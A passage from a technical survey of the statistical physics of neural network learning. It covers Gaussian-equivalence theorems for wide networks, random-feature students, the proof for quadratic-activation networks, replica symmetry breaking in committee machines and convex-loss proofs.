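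As stated, the bound also applies to networks narrower than the input, since at n ~ d it vanishes if k is much larger than d^{2/3}. This case is less certain because the proof outline assumes proportional widths when it bounds the fluctuations of the free entropy.

### Removing layers one at a time

For deep networks, the theorem removes the last hidden layer, which leaves a network with one layer fewer and noisier labels, and repeats this until only a linear unit remains. Let s₀ = 1, and for layer ℓ let

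s_ℓ = E σ(√s_{ℓ−1} z)², m_ℓ = E σ′(√s_{ℓ−1} z), ν_ℓ = s_ℓ − s_{ℓ−1} m_ℓ²,

where z is a standard Gaussian number. Each layer multiplies the signal by m_ℓ and adds noise of variance ν_ℓ, which the later layers rescale. With two hidden layers, the linear unit has signal variance m₁²m₂² and extra noise ν₂ + m₂²ν₁.

The activation σ(x) = tanh(2x) satisfies the hypotheses. With this activation, adding a second hidden layer lowers the signal variance from 0.532 to 0.409 and raises the noise variance from 0.103 to 0.152, so the noise-to-signal ratio rises from 0.19 to 0.37. With label noise Δ = 0.1 and two examples per input dimension, the optimal student leaves unexplained 36% of the variance of the one-layer teacher's output and 50% of the variance of the two-layer teacher's output.

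### How the proofs work

Both proofs interpolate between the two models, as the proof for few hidden units does, but along a path fixed in advance. At position t, the teacher's output is

√(1−t) λ⁰(x) + √t (μ₁ u · x/√d + √ν ξ).

The interpolating model is the network at t = 0 and the linear model at t = 1. The proof must show that the free entropy hardly changes as t goes from 0 to 1.

1. The Nishimori identity again removes the part of the derivative that comes from the student's posterior, which leaves the part from the law of the data.
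2. In that part, Gaussian integration by parts over the readout weights leaves a sum over pairs of training examples. The network contributes the matrix (1/k) Σᵢ σ(hᵢ)σ(hᵢ′), where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the teacher's hidden inputs on the two examples. The linear model contributes μ₁² x · x′/d, plus ν when the two examples are the same.
3. On the diagonal, the network's entry is an average of k terms with mean μ₁² + ν, so the two matrices agree up to small fluctuations.
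4. Off the diagonal, the average over the hidden weights is Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) sˡ, with s = x · x′/d. Two independent inputs are nearly orthogonal, so s is about 1/√d. The linear term μ₁²s cancels against the linear model, and the first non-linear term for an odd activation is of order s³.

Because of step 4, the proof needs no conjecture about specialisation. It expands in the overlaps between the inputs of two examples, which are small because the inputs are independent Gaussian vectors. The replica calculation requires the assumption that the overlaps between the weight vectors of two networks stay small.

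The remaining difficulty is adding up n² small differences, each of typical size r. The proof multiplies their sum by the fluctuation of ln Z(D)/n, which is of order √(1/n + 1/d). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the total by about n r √(1/n + 1/d). When n ~ d, this bound vanishes only if r is much smaller than 1/√d.

An average over k hidden units fluctuates by about 1/√k around its mean. With r = 1/√k, the total is √[(n/k)(1 + n/d)], the troublesome term in the 2023 bound. The 2025 proof avoids this term by also integrating over the hidden weights before applying Cauchy–Schwarz. To do this, it gradually rotates the hidden inputs of one example from an independent copy to their actual values. At each angle, the direction of change is Gaussian, independent of the current value and outside the activation function, so integration by parts applies. Each integration produces another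 overlap between two examples, and r effectively falls to 1/d, so the total is of order 1/√d when n ~ d.

In a deep network, the outputs of one hidden layer are the inputs of the next, so the outputs for different examples must also be nearly orthogonal. An odd activation ensures this. If the activation had a non-zero mean, all the output vectors would share a common component.

### Comparison with the replica prediction

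| | Prediction of Cui and colleagues | 2023 theorem | 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | n ~ d ~ k | n much smaller than k | n ~ d ~ k, and somewhat larger n |
| Hidden layers | any fixed number | one | any fixed number |
| Activation | mean zero, including centred ReLU | odd, three derivatives | odd, two derivatives |
| Weights | Gaussian in every layer | Gaussian in every layer | Gaussian in every layer |
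| Inputs | Gaussian, any covariance | independent Gaussian entries | independent Gaussian entries |
| Output function f | identity or sign | smooth and bounded | smooth and odd |
| Label noise | may be zero | positive | positive |

Neither theorem covers the centred ReLU network, the example whose posterior Cui and colleagues sampled, because its activation is neither odd nor differentiable at zero. The restriction to odd activations is probably technical, because a quadratic part would add a difference of order s² = 1/d for each pair of examples, and the counting argument above still works with differences of that size. There is no theorem for sign labels either, since the sign function is not smooth.

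The theorems also leave open whether a linear student reaches the optimal error on the network's data. They compare two students, each learning from a teacher of its own kind, and Camilli and colleagues point out that this implies nothing about a student of one kind trained on data from the other.

A short argument fills this gap for ridge regression. Its prediction on a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The squared error, averaged over teachers, therefore depends on the teacher only through the covariances of its outputs, E λ⁰(x)λ⁰(x′). These covariances are the same for every k, because the hidden units are independent and the readout weights have mean zero. For a smooth odd activation and n ~ d, their matrix differs from that of the noisy linear model by a matrix whose norm vanishes. Ridge regression thus has the same average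 error on data from the network as on data from the linear model, for which it is optimal with the best penalty.

This holds at any width, so in the limit a network's optimal error is never higher than the linear model's. The difficult half of the equivalence, that no student does better, is false for networks with a few hidden units, where the optimal student specialises. The 2025 theorem proves it for wide networks. Together, the two halves confirm that ridge regression is Bayes-optimal at n ~ d for plain regression with smooth odd activations. In classification, linear students are not quite optimal. Cui and colleagues calculated that, for a teacher with two hidden layers of tanh(2x) units, logistic regression comes within about 10⁻⁴ of the optimal error and ridge classification within about 10⁻³.

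### Students with a frozen first layer

A random-feature student keeps its first layer frozen at random weights and trains only the second. With p frozen units and weight vectors fⱼ, its output is (1/√p) Σⱼ cⱼ σ(fⱼ · x/√d), and training chooses the numbers cⱼ. The training problem is convex whenever the loss is, but the non-linear features are not Gaussian, which blocks most exact methods. Gaussian equivalence removes the obstacle by replacing each feature with

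μ₁ fⱼ · x/√d + √ν zⱼ,

where the zⱼ are independent Gaussian noise. Here the near-orthogonality of the random weights matters: the non-linear parts of two units have a covariance of order (fᵢ · fⱼ/d)² or smaller, so they are almost uncorrelated. The replacement preserves the mean and covariance of the features in the limit.

Hu and Lu proved in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) that replacing the random features with Gaussian ones preserves the training and test errors when n, d and p grow in proportion. They assume Gaussian inputs, Gaussian frozen weights that are independent of the data, a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex regulariser, and an odd activation with three bounded derivatives. The result for the test error also requires the training error of the Gaussian model, with two small terms added to the loss, to have a differentiable limit.

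Their proof swaps the examples one at a time from the non-linear features to the Gaussian ones. For each swap, they compare the trained student with one trained without that example. The latter's output on the missing example is a sum of many weakly correlated terms, none of which dominates, so this output is nearly Gaussian and the swap barely changes the minimum of the loss. All n swaps together change the training error by about 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, the two models had almost the same errors, both for regression with ReLU features and for classification with tanh features and the logistic loss. Hu and Lu expect the theorem to extend to activations such as ReLU.

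This theorem does not apply directly to a wide teacher, because its labels depend on a single direction of the input. Cui and colleagues derived their formulas for wide teachers by first replacing the teacher with its noisy linear equivalent. They describe this step as heuristic reasoning that has a firm basis in some settings. For squared loss with weight decay, the covariance argument above justifies it, because the predictions of a random-feature student are also linear in the labels.

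### The cost of freezing the first layer

A frozen first layer costs accuracy even when data are plentiful. Suppose n/d is very large but still fixed as d grows. The student then finds the best linear combination of its features, and its remaining problem is that p noisy features do not determine the d entries of x. Estimating x from them is the one-unit linear problem with a change of roles: the p frozen units act as training examples, and their non-linear part acts as label noise. The relative error E on the linear part of the teacher therefore solves the earlier quadratic equation,

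E² + (p/d + ν/μ₁² − 1) E − ν/μ₁² = 0.

With tanh(2x) as the activation of both teacher and student, ν/μ₁² is 0.194, and the equation gives the following errors.

| Frozen units p/d | Relative error on the linear part | Error above label noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.114 |
| infinitely many | 0 | 0.103 |

The Bayes-optimal student and ridge regression on the raw inputs both reach an error of 0.103 with enough data. A student with as many frozen units as input dimensions has almost three times this error.

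### When Gaussian equivalence fails

Gaussian equivalence can fail with more data. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study random features with n and p both of order d². They show that the Gaussian model predicts the wrong error when the labels depend on a few directions of the input and either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

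Their simplest example is regression on all quadratic polynomials of the input, with labels proportional to (u · x)² − 1 for one unit vector u. The trained student's output on a new input is approximately

a (G₁² − 1)/√2 + b G₂,

where G₁ = u · x, G₂ is an independent Gaussian number, and a and b are constants. The first term has the skewed shape of a squared Gaussian, and it does not become Gaussian as d grows. The Gaussian model reproduces the mean and covariance of output and label, which are all that a squared loss depends on. A hinge loss or a count of misclassified inputs depends on the whole distribution, and the Gaussian model gets it wrong.

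*Universality* is the general term for such replacements, but authors use it for different properties. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) distinguishes universality of performance, where the errors agree, from universality of the score, where the student's output on a new input is Gaussian. In the quadratic example with squared losses, only the first holds. The 2026 paper also gives examples where neither holds.

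Wen and colleagues repair the equivalence by keeping the non-Gaussian term along the few directions that determine the labels and replacing everything else with Gaussian variables. They prove that this conditional Gaussian model gives the correct training and test errors for random features at n ~ p ~ d², for a large class of losses and labels. The model remains tractable because it adds only a few non-Gaussian variables to a Gaussian problem.

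The failure depends on the teacher having a few dominant directions. When the labels are a quadratic polynomial whose matrix has no dominant eigenvalue, the student's output is Gaussian and the original equivalence holds. This covers the quadratic part of a wide teacher with readout weights of similar size, because its variance is spread over about d eigenvalues of comparable size. If a few strong units produce most of a wide teacher's output, the plain Gaussian model is unreliable at n ~ d².

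## The proof for wide networks with quadratic activation

For wide networks and n ~ d², the quadratic activation σ(x) = x² is the only one for which the optimal error has been fully proved. Xu and colleagues published the proof in 2025, and three of the four authors had also worked on the prediction. The earlier paper by Maillard and colleagues outlined a proof that rested on two conjectures. The first was that Gaussian matrices can replace the measurement matrices Z_μ = (x_μx_μᵀ − I)/√d without changing the free entropy. The second was that the resulting matrix problem obeys the one-unit formula, with matrix denoising in place of the estimation of single weights. Xu and colleagues prove both, using adaptive interpolation for the second. They report that the earlier paper had suggested analysing a message-passing algorithm for that step.

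### What the theorems state

The main theorem concerns any symmetric matrix S⁰ that a student observes through labels

y_μ = φ(Tr[Z_μS⁰]) + Gaussian noise, with n/d² → α₂.

It has three hypotheses.

- The probability density of S⁰ is proportional to exp(−d Tr V(S)), where V is a smooth, strictly convex function. A second version covers positive semi-definite matrices of rank k < d. In both, rotating S⁰ does not change its probability.
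- For every matrix S with bounded eigenvalues, Tr[ZS] becomes Gaussian as d grows, uniformly over all such S.
- φ is continuous almost everywhere, and its output has a bounded moment of some order above two.

Under these hypotheses, the free entropy E ln Z(D)/d² converges to the replica-symmetric formula. A second theorem gives the generalisation error by proving that, for all α₂ outside a countable set, the absolute value of the overlap Tr(SS⁰)/d between a sampled student and the teacher converges to the maximiser q* of the formula.

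The third theorem applies this to the two-layer network with Gaussian weights, readout weights all equal to one, a width ratio γ = k/d different from 1, and a little Gaussian noise after the activation. The rescaled error converges to γ(1 + 1/γ − q*), as Maillard and colleagues had predicted. None of the three theorems relies on an unproved assumption like the one in the committee-machine theorem.

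### Gaussian measurements

Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of a fixed matrix S. In the basis of its eigenvectors, a Gaussian input x has independent standard Gaussian coordinates uᵢ, so

Tr[ZS] = (1/√d) Σᵢ λᵢ(uᵢ² − 1).

This is a sum of d independent terms. If no eigenvalue dominates, the sum is approximately Gaussian for large d by the central limit theorem, with variance 2 Tr(S²)/d. If G is a symmetric Gaussian matrix with off-diagonal variance 1/d and diagonal variance 2/d, then Tr[GS] is exactly Gaussian with the same variance.

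For a teacher with γ = ½, the skewness of Tr[ZS⁰] is about 6/√d, which gives 0.42 at d = 200 and 0.06 at d = 10,000. For a single quadratic unit, the skewness is 2.83 for every d, which is why this step needs a wide network.

The convergence has to be uniform because the proof also applies it to students drawn from the posterior. To isolate one example, the proof conditions on all the others. The student is then independent of that example but could be any matrix consistent with the remaining data, so the bound must hold for all such matrices at once.

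The replacement itself is gradual. Xu and colleagues rotate every measurement matrix at the same time,

U_μ(t) = cos(t) Z_μ + sin(t) G_μ,

with t running from 0 to π/2. The derivative of the free entropy is a sum over n examples divided by d². Since n/d² is constant, it is enough that the contribution of each example tends to zero, however slowly. A central limit theorem without a rate therefore suffices. They adapt the argument from earlier work on fitting an ellipsoid through random points, where the unknown is also a symmetric matrix and each point measures it in the same way.

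### Interpolation for a rotationally invariant matrix

With Gaussian measurements, the problem has the same form as learning one unit, except that the unknown is a matrix with dependent entries. At position t on the interpolation path, the student receives labels that depend on

√(1−t) Tr[G_μS⁰] + √(2R₂(t)) V_μ + √(2ρt − 2R₂(t)) U_μ, with ρ = 1 + 1/γ for the network,

where the student again knows V_μ but not U_μ. It also receives a noisy copy of the whole matrix, √R₁(t) S⁰ plus Gaussian noise, so the path ends at the matrix denoising problem.

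R₁ and R₂ are single numbers here because one overlap, Q = Tr(SS⁰)/d, describes each pair of networks. With one overlap, the path satisfies the volume condition automatically, as it does for a network with one hidden unit. This is why an unconditional theorem exists for a network with d/2 hidden units but not for a committee machine with two.

The new difficulty is to show that ln Z(D) is nearly the same for every data set. The one-unit proof relies on the independence of the weights. Xu and colleagues instead write S⁰ = OΛOᵀ, where O contains the eigenvectors and Λ the eigenvalues. Rotating all the Gaussian matrices by O leaves their distribution unchanged, so the eigenvectors add no more to the fluctuations than the Gaussian matrices already do. Only the d eigenvalues remain. Their joint density is proportional to

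∏_{i<j} |λᵢ − λⱼ| · exp(−d Σᵢ V(λᵢ)).

The eigenvalues are far from independent, since the product pushes them apart, but this helps. If V is strictly convex, the logarithm of the density is strictly concave, and the eigenvalues satisfy a **Poincaré inequality**: for any smooth function g,

Var g(λ) ≤ (C/d) E Σᵢ (∂g/∂λᵢ)².

The inequality bounds the variance of g = Σᵢ λᵢ² by a constant, whereas the variance would grow like d if the λᵢ were independent. Applied to the free entropy, it implies that ln Z(D), which is of order d², fluctuates by at most order d between data sets. The proof that Q concentrates then follows the one-unit proof, including the small amount of extra information given to the student.

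These bounds are loose at finite size. The hint's strength is at least ½d^(−1/8), which is 0.26 at d = 200. For γ = ½, a noisy copy of S⁰ at that strength would reduce the error by about a third without any labels. The theorem therefore does not explain why the GAMP-RIE runs of Maillard and colleagues at d = 100 and 200 agree so closely with the formula.

### Why γ = 1 is missing

Pushing all eigenvalues in the same direction leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the repulsion does not resist such a shift and V has to. For Gaussian weights and γ > 1,

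V(x) = (γ/2) x − ((γ − 1)/2) ln x, with V″(x) = (γ − 1)/(2x²).

For γ < 1, the zero eigenvalues repel the others, and the effective curvature is (1 − γ)/(2x²). In both cases the curvature is positive over any bounded range of eigenvalues, which is enough for the proof. At γ = 1, V(x) = x/2 is linear, so the curvature vanishes and the proof of the Poincaré inequality fails.

Xu and colleagues expect this gap to be an artefact of their technique. A direct calculation supports them. The eigenvalues are functions of the kd Gaussian weights, and the ordinary Poincaré inequality for Gaussian variables gives

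Var g(λ) ≤ (4/k) E Σᵢ λᵢ (∂g/∂λᵢ)²

for every γ, including 1. For g = Σᵢ λᵢ, the right-hand side is 4/γ and the true variance is 2/γ. The largest eigenvalue is bounded with overwhelming probability, so this inequality is about as strong as the one in the proof. Using it would still take some work, because the published argument first cuts off large eigenvalues, and the truncated matrix no longer comes from Gaussian weights.

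### The free entropy of matrix denoising

At t = 1, the proof needs the limit of the denoising free entropy, which earlier work had established. Maillard and colleagues include a short proof of this limit that makes no extra assumptions and shows where the closed form comes from.

The student observes Y = √r S⁰ plus noise. For fixed eigenvalues of S, the posterior depends on the eigenvectors only through Tr(YS), and averaging over rotations gives the HCIZ integral. For arbitrary matrices A and B, the limit of this integral is explicit except for one term. That term measures how unlikely it is that adding Gaussian noise to A produces a matrix with the eigenvalues of B, and it is usually very hard to compute.

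In denoising, Y really is a noisy version of √r S⁰. Adding the noise to √r S⁰ produces the eigenvalues of Y with probability close to one, so the difficult term is zero. This leaves the logarithmic energy of those eigenvalues and a few elementary terms.

This argument uses the rotational invariance of S⁰ but not the convexity of V. Xu and colleagues need convexity only to control fluctuations.

### From the free entropy to the error

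As in the one-unit case, the error follows from the I-MMSE relation. Applying this relation to a faint noisy copy of S⁰ would give only the average overlap. To control the overlap of each sampled student, Xu and colleagues use an observation of the 2p-fold tensor product of S⁰, whose entries are products of 2p entries of S⁰. They first prove a separate formula for the free entropy of this tensor problem.

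Differentiating the combined free entropy gives, for every p,

limsup E⟨Q^{2p}⟩ ≤ (q*)^{2p}.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that |Q| exceeds q* + ε is then at most (q*/(q* + ε))^{2p} in the limit. Since p can be arbitrarily large, the limiting probability is zero. An argument from the one-unit proof excludes smaller values of |Q|. The absolute value again allows for the sign ambiguity that arises when φ is even. For a network with equal readouts, S and S⁰ are both positive semi-definite, so Q cannot be negative.

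The derivative determines q* only if the formula has a single maximiser, which is why a countable set of ratios is excluded. This restriction is generally not just a technicality, because at an excluded α₂ two maximisers tie and the optimal error jumps. More data cannot increase the optimal error, so at the jump it must lie between its values just before and just after. For the quadratic network, Maillard and colleagues found a single solution at every setting they examined, so there is probably no ratio to exclude.

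### From the network back to the matrix

The results so far concern a matrix measured with independent Gaussian noise. The network's labels are slightly different, because its noise enters before the activation. Expanding the squares in the rescaled label gives

√d (y − 1 − Δ) = Tr[ZS⁰] + √d (Tr S⁰/d − 1) + √d Δ (‖z‖²/k − 1) + (2√(Δd)/k) Σᵢ zᵢhᵢ + √Δ₀ ζ,

where hᵢ is the hidden input of unit i, zᵢ its noise, and ζ the extra noise after the activation. Δ₀ is the variance of the extra noise on this rescaled label, and hence Δ₀/d on the original one. (The paper's definition of the network omits the factor 1/d, but its proof uses it.)

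The term with Tr S⁰ is typically of size √(2/k), so it vanishes as k grows. The two terms with z have variances of about 2Δ²/γ and 4Δ/γ, which add up to the predicted Δ_S = 2Δ(2 + Δ)/γ. For γ = ½ and Δ = 0.0625, these variances are about 0.016 and 0.5.

These terms are not exactly Gaussian, and the variance of the last one depends on the weights through xᵀS⁰x/d. This quantity is close to 1, but at d = 200 and γ = ½ it varies by about 0.17 from one input to another. The noise therefore carries some information about the teacher, and the proof has to show that the total from d² labels is negligible.

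Xu and colleagues gradually replace the network's noise with Gaussian noise and show that the free entropy hardly changes. They also give the student a noisy observation of one off-diagonal entry of S⁰. By symmetry, the derivative of the free entropy with respect to the strength of this observation gives the average error on all the entries. The free entropy is convex in this strength, so if two free entropies are close for all strengths, their derivatives are close too. The errors of the network and of the matrix problem therefore agree in the limit.

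This step uses the extra noise to keep the variance of the Gaussian part above Δ₀ along the whole path, and one of the bounds grows like (Δ_S/Δ₀ + 1)¹² as Δ₀ shrinks. Xu and colleagues believe that the noise is unnecessary. Its variance can be arbitrarily small, so it has no practical effect on the predicted error.

### What happens without label noise

The theorems assume noisy labels, so they do not cover the noiseless network, for which Maillard and colleagues predicted exact learning above α₂ = γ − γ²/2 for γ ≤ 1. For the matrix problem with γ < 1, the theorems still imply half of this prediction, that exact learning is possible above the threshold. A student with noiseless measurements can add noise to them, so its optimal error is at most the proved error for any positive noise level. Above the threshold, the proved error tends to zero as the noise does.

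The other half, that fewer examples leave a positive error, does not follow, because the error could in principle drop suddenly when the noise becomes exactly zero. For k ≥ d, counting the unknowns as before settles both halves of the matrix question, because determining the d(d + 1)/2 entries of S⁰ takes that many independent linear measurements.

The theorems also give no bounds on running time. Xu and colleagues prove that Gaussian measurements give the same free entropy and optimal error, but they do not prove that GAMP-RIE behaves the same way on them.

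### Higher Hermite parts

A linear part in the activation causes no difficulty, because the average of y_μx_μ estimates its d coefficients well once n is much larger than d. Xu and colleagues use this to cover teachers that are general quadratic polynomials of the input.

If the activation has a cubic part, the labels also depend on the array Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ⊗wᵢ⊗wᵢ, which at d = 150 has 573,800 independent entries, compared with 11,325 for S⁰. The student can learn this array only through the weights. Two networks with the same S⁰ can have different cubic arrays, so the labels are no longer noisy linear measurements of one matrix.

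The predictions for the universal phase treat the cubic and higher parts as extra label noise. These parts are a fixed function of the same weights that the student is trying to learn, so a proof would have to show that they provide no useful information until the student specialises. For odd activations, the 2025 reduction to a linear model shows this only for sample sizes much smaller than d^{3/2}.

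Past the specialisation transition, the interpolation path has to change. The student then has partial information about individual weight vectors as well as about S⁰, so the problem at t = 1 must include noisy observations of both. The noisy weight vectors reveal directions in the input space. Given these directions, the eigenvectors of S⁰ are no longer uniformly distributed, so the derivation of the denoising formula does not apply. At the corresponding point in the replica calculation, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* replaced the true distribution of S with a simpler one, which made the result an approximation.

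If μ₂ = 0, the matrix disappears from the formula, which removes this obstacle. A proof would still have to control the overlaps of the k pairs of student and teacher units as k grows.

### Other weights and readouts

With non-Gaussian weights, the measurement matrices can still be replaced, because that step requires only bounded eigenvalues, but the denoising step fails because S⁰ is no longer rotationally invariant. Guilhem Semerjian's denoising conjecture would extend the formula to these weights, but the earlier information bound for binary weights shows that the conjecture cannot hold at every signal strength. Maillard and colleagues describe a weaker version that concerns only the best estimator that is a low-degree polynomial of the data. It does not have the same consequence for the optimal error.

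Random readout weights are a milder case. The matrix (1/k) Σᵢ vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ is still rotationally invariant when the wᵢ are Gaussian, but its density generally does not have the form exp(−d Tr V(S)), so the theorem does not cover it. The Poincaré inequality for Gaussian weights still applies, and the bounded readouts affect only its constant, which suggests that this gap can be closed.

### Extensions up to December 2026

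Xu and colleagues extend their theorems to rectangular matrices and sketch the changes to the proof. The extension confirms an earlier prediction for bilinear sequence regression, a model in which each input is a sequence of L tokens with d random entries each. The label depends on the input through a product of two random matrices, and the number of examples is proportional to Ld.

A limited search of work up to December 2026 found no theorem that extends the result to activations with higher-order Hermite components or to non-Gaussian weights. Barbier and colleagues discuss a possible route to a proof for one hidden layer in an appendix. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (May 2026) still uses a heuristic argument for activations with μ₂ = 0.

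## Students that minimise a training loss: calculations and proofs

Practitioners usually train one network to a low loss instead of averaging over a posterior. The same replica calculation gives the typical error of such a student when applied to the distribution proportional to exp(−βL(W)) as β → ∞. The calculation is harder because the Nishimori identity, which allows the teacher to be replaced by a student sampled from the posterior, no longer holds.

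### Separate overlaps for teacher and student

One overlap per pair of units is enough to describe a Bayes-optimal student, but a loss-minimising student requires three quantities. For a single unit, these are the student's overlap m with the teacher, the overlap q between two students trained on the same data, and the student's squared length Q = ‖w‖²/d.

The linear unit with α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5 shows the difference. Ridge regression with penalty c has an error above the noise of 1 − 2m + Q. Random matrix theory gives m = 1 − cχ, where χ is the positive solution of cχ² + (c + α₁ − 1)χ − 1 = 0, and

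1 − 2m + Q = (c²χ² + PΔ)/(1 − P), with P = α₁χ²/(1 + χ)².

| Penalty c | m | Q | Error above noise | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 1.204 | 0.373 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.281 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.279 | 0.402 | 0.10 |

At c = Δ = 0.5 the student is the posterior mean, and m equals Q by the Nishimori identity. With a weaker penalty the student fits some of the noise and becomes longer than the teacher, while with a stronger penalty it is too short.

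Ridge regression has a single minimiser, so two students trained on the same data coincide and q = Q. A non-convex loss can have many minimisers with almost the same loss, so q may take several values.

### The stability test and replica symmetry breaking

Replica symmetry has to hold for the error formula to be correct in its simplest form. Physicists check this with a stability test, which they call the replicon or de Almeida–Thouless condition. Imagine perturbing the evidence about each weight by a small random amount. The weights change, so the student's outputs on the training examples change, and the new residuals alter the evidence about the weights. One such round multiplies the mean square of the perturbation by

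P = α₁ · E[f′²] · E[g′²].

f′ measures how much a weight responds to the evidence about it, and g′ measures how much an example's loss gradient responds to the student's predicted output. The perturbation dies out if P is below 1 and grows if P is above 1. When it grows, a tiny change in the problem moves the student to a different state. The loss then has many separated near-minima, and the replica-symmetric formula is wrong.

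For ridge regression, f′ = χ and |g′| = 1/(1 + χ), which gives the P in the table. As the penalty tends to zero, P tends to α₁ for α₁ < 1 and to 1/α₁ for α₁ > 1. This limit equals 1 only at one example per weight (α₁ = 1), where the error of unpenalised regression diverges.

When replica symmetry fails, the simplest correction is one-step replica symmetry breaking. It assumes that students form clusters and that two students have overlap q₁ if they belong to the same cluster and a lower overlap q₀ otherwise. This adds two unknowns to the calculation, the second overlap and the probability that two students come from different clusters. Further steps add clusters within clusters. In the limit of infinitely many steps, called full replica symmetry breaking, the overlap takes a continuous range of values.

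The stability test is local. In some models a distant group of solutions can become dominant while the replica-symmetric solution still passes the test, so it is also necessary to compare the free entropies of all the solutions found.

### Fully connected networks with many hidden units

*Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* (Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, late 1990s) gave the first replica treatment of a fully connected soft committee machine. The machine has k units with activation erf(x/√2), where k is large but much smaller than d, and all weight vectors have a fixed length. At a finite training temperature 1/β, the student specialises abruptly when n is of order kd. Below this transition, the error, defined with a factor ½, is 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015 at every temperature. This equals the variance of the teacher's non-linear part. The student's non-linear part has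 the same variance and is uncorrelated with the teacher's, so the variance enters twice and the factor ½ cancels the doubling.

As the temperature tends to zero, the transition moves to n = kd, one example per weight, and the error is zero above that point. Ahr and colleagues also found a second transition inside the unspecialised state. Beyond it, two students trained on the same data resemble each other unit by unit, but neither resembles the teacher. They warned that replica symmetry might fail there.

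They then trained a network with d = 150 and k = 10 by stochastic gradient descent on five examples per weight. Training halted at plateaus. For small learning rates, the pairs of training and test errors on these plateaus lay close to the theoretical curve. The theory did not predict which plateau a run would reach, because the temperature has no known counterpart in gradient descent.

Nwemadji and colleagues extended the calculation to general activations, losses and weight decay, again for k much smaller than d and under replica symmetry. Their equations have a memorisation solution in addition to the unspecialised and specialised ones. In the memorisation solution, different students agree on what each unit does, but their units do not align with the teacher's, so they generalise badly.

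With σ(x) = x², weight decay c = 0.1 and β = 10, only the unspecialised solution exists up to about 0.7 examples per weight. Above that ratio, two other solutions also exist, and the specialised one has the highest free entropy of the three.

For ReLU units, the specialisation transition is continuous at β = 10, in agreement with earlier approximate calculations, but discontinuous at large β. For erf units, it is discontinuous at every temperature. In the limit of pure loss minimisation, the student moves from memorisation to specialisation, whereas the Bayes-optimal student has no memorisation phase.

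Nwemadji and colleagues tested these predictions with Langevin dynamics, gradient descent with added noise that samples exp(−βL) if it runs long enough. They used k = 10 and d = 500, one data set, and 500 samples per point. At each sample size, runs started near the teacher or runs started from random weights matched one of the predicted solutions, even though the theory assumes large k. With erf units, runs from random weights reached the specialised solution only at larger sample sizes than predicted. The dynamics may have a hard phase there, and they suggest that explaining it could require replica symmetry breaking.

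Plain gradient descent with noiseless labels and c = 0.01 gave similar results. From random starts it reached errors close to the memorisation prediction. It specialised at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for erf, although the optimal error is already zero at 1 example per weight.

The best weight decay c differs before and after specialisation. With erf units, Δ = 10⁻⁴ and β = 1/Δ, the student matches the posterior when βc = 1. A smaller c increases the error before specialisation but leaves the transition at one example per weight. A larger c lowers the error before specialisation towards the optimal error, but it delays specialisation, and the delay grows without limit as c grows. Strong weight decay plausibly lowers the error by keeping the erf units in their linear range, which removes the student's own non-linear error.

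### The tree committee machine

In *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (September 2026), Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta solved a model in which replica symmetry breaking can be followed explicitly. Each of the k hidden units sees its own d/k inputs, so the network has d weights and α₁ = n/d is the number of examples per weight. The units use erf(x), the student is given the readout weights, and k goes to infinity after d. The training loss is the squared error with a penalty c = c₀α₁.

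The error depends on the student's squared length Q and its overlap m with the teacher. On a new input, the outputs of the two networks are jointly Gaussian with variances V(Q) and V(1) and covariance C, where

V(Q) = (2/π) arcsin(2Q/(1 + 2Q)), C = (2/π) arcsin(2m/√(3(1 + 2Q))).

In regression, the generalisation error, defined as half the mean squared error, is ½[V(Q) + V(1) − 2C]. In classification, the student predicts the wrong sign with probability arccos(C/√(V(Q)V(1)))/π. For Q = 1 and m = 0.9, these errors are 0.055 and 15.6%.

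Regression is replica symmetric at every sample size and penalty examined, although the loss is not convex. The error behaves much like that of ridge regression. With a weak penalty, it drops close to zero once n exceeds d. A weaker penalty always lowers the error when n is above d, while an intermediate penalty is best when n is below d.

Classification is different because the student fits its real-valued output to labels of ±1, which it cannot match exactly. With few examples, the solution is replica symmetric. If the penalty c₀ is small, replica symmetry breaks fully over a window of intermediate sample sizes. At larger sample sizes the system becomes replica symmetric again, with a much larger overlap with the teacher and a sharp drop in the error. The transition out of the window is discontinuous at c₀ = 0.001 and continuous for somewhat larger penalties. If the penalty is large enough,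 the window disappears.

Annesi and colleagues approximate the broken phase by one-step replica symmetry breaking, and checked this by solving the equations with 20 steps. At c₀ = 0.001 and α₁ = 5, going from the replica-symmetric solution to one step changes Q substantially at low temperature. Further steps change Q only slightly and leave the other quantities practically unchanged, so one step is enough to calculate the error. Because m and Q take a single value even in the broken phase, and only the student–student overlap varies, all the clusters have the same test error.

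Gradient descent results for d = 2,000 and k = 20, averaged over 20 runs, agreed with these predictions, including those for the broken phase. Annesi and colleagues found that the minima in that phase are marginal, meaning that the smallest curvature of the penalised loss is zero. This explains why gradient descent is slow there, and they attribute a small mismatch with the predicted curvature spectrum to that slowness.

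### Convex losses

All the results described so far are predictions. When the training loss is convex in the trained weights, replica symmetry holds and the formula has been proved in many models, including ridge regression, the LASSO (least squares with an absolute-value penalty) and logistic regression. There are similar theorems for students with a frozen first layer.

A common proof uses Gordon's Gaussian min-max theorem. One writes training as a minimisation over the weights w and a maximisation over one extra number u_μ per example, so that the inputs enter only through uᵀXw. The theorem then bounds the training loss from below by the minimum of a simpler problem, in which two Gaussian vectors replace the n × d matrix X. Solving the simpler problem involves only a few numbers, the same ones as in the replica formula. If the original problem is convex in w and concave in u, the minimisation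 and maximisation can be swapped, and the same comparison also gives the upper bound.

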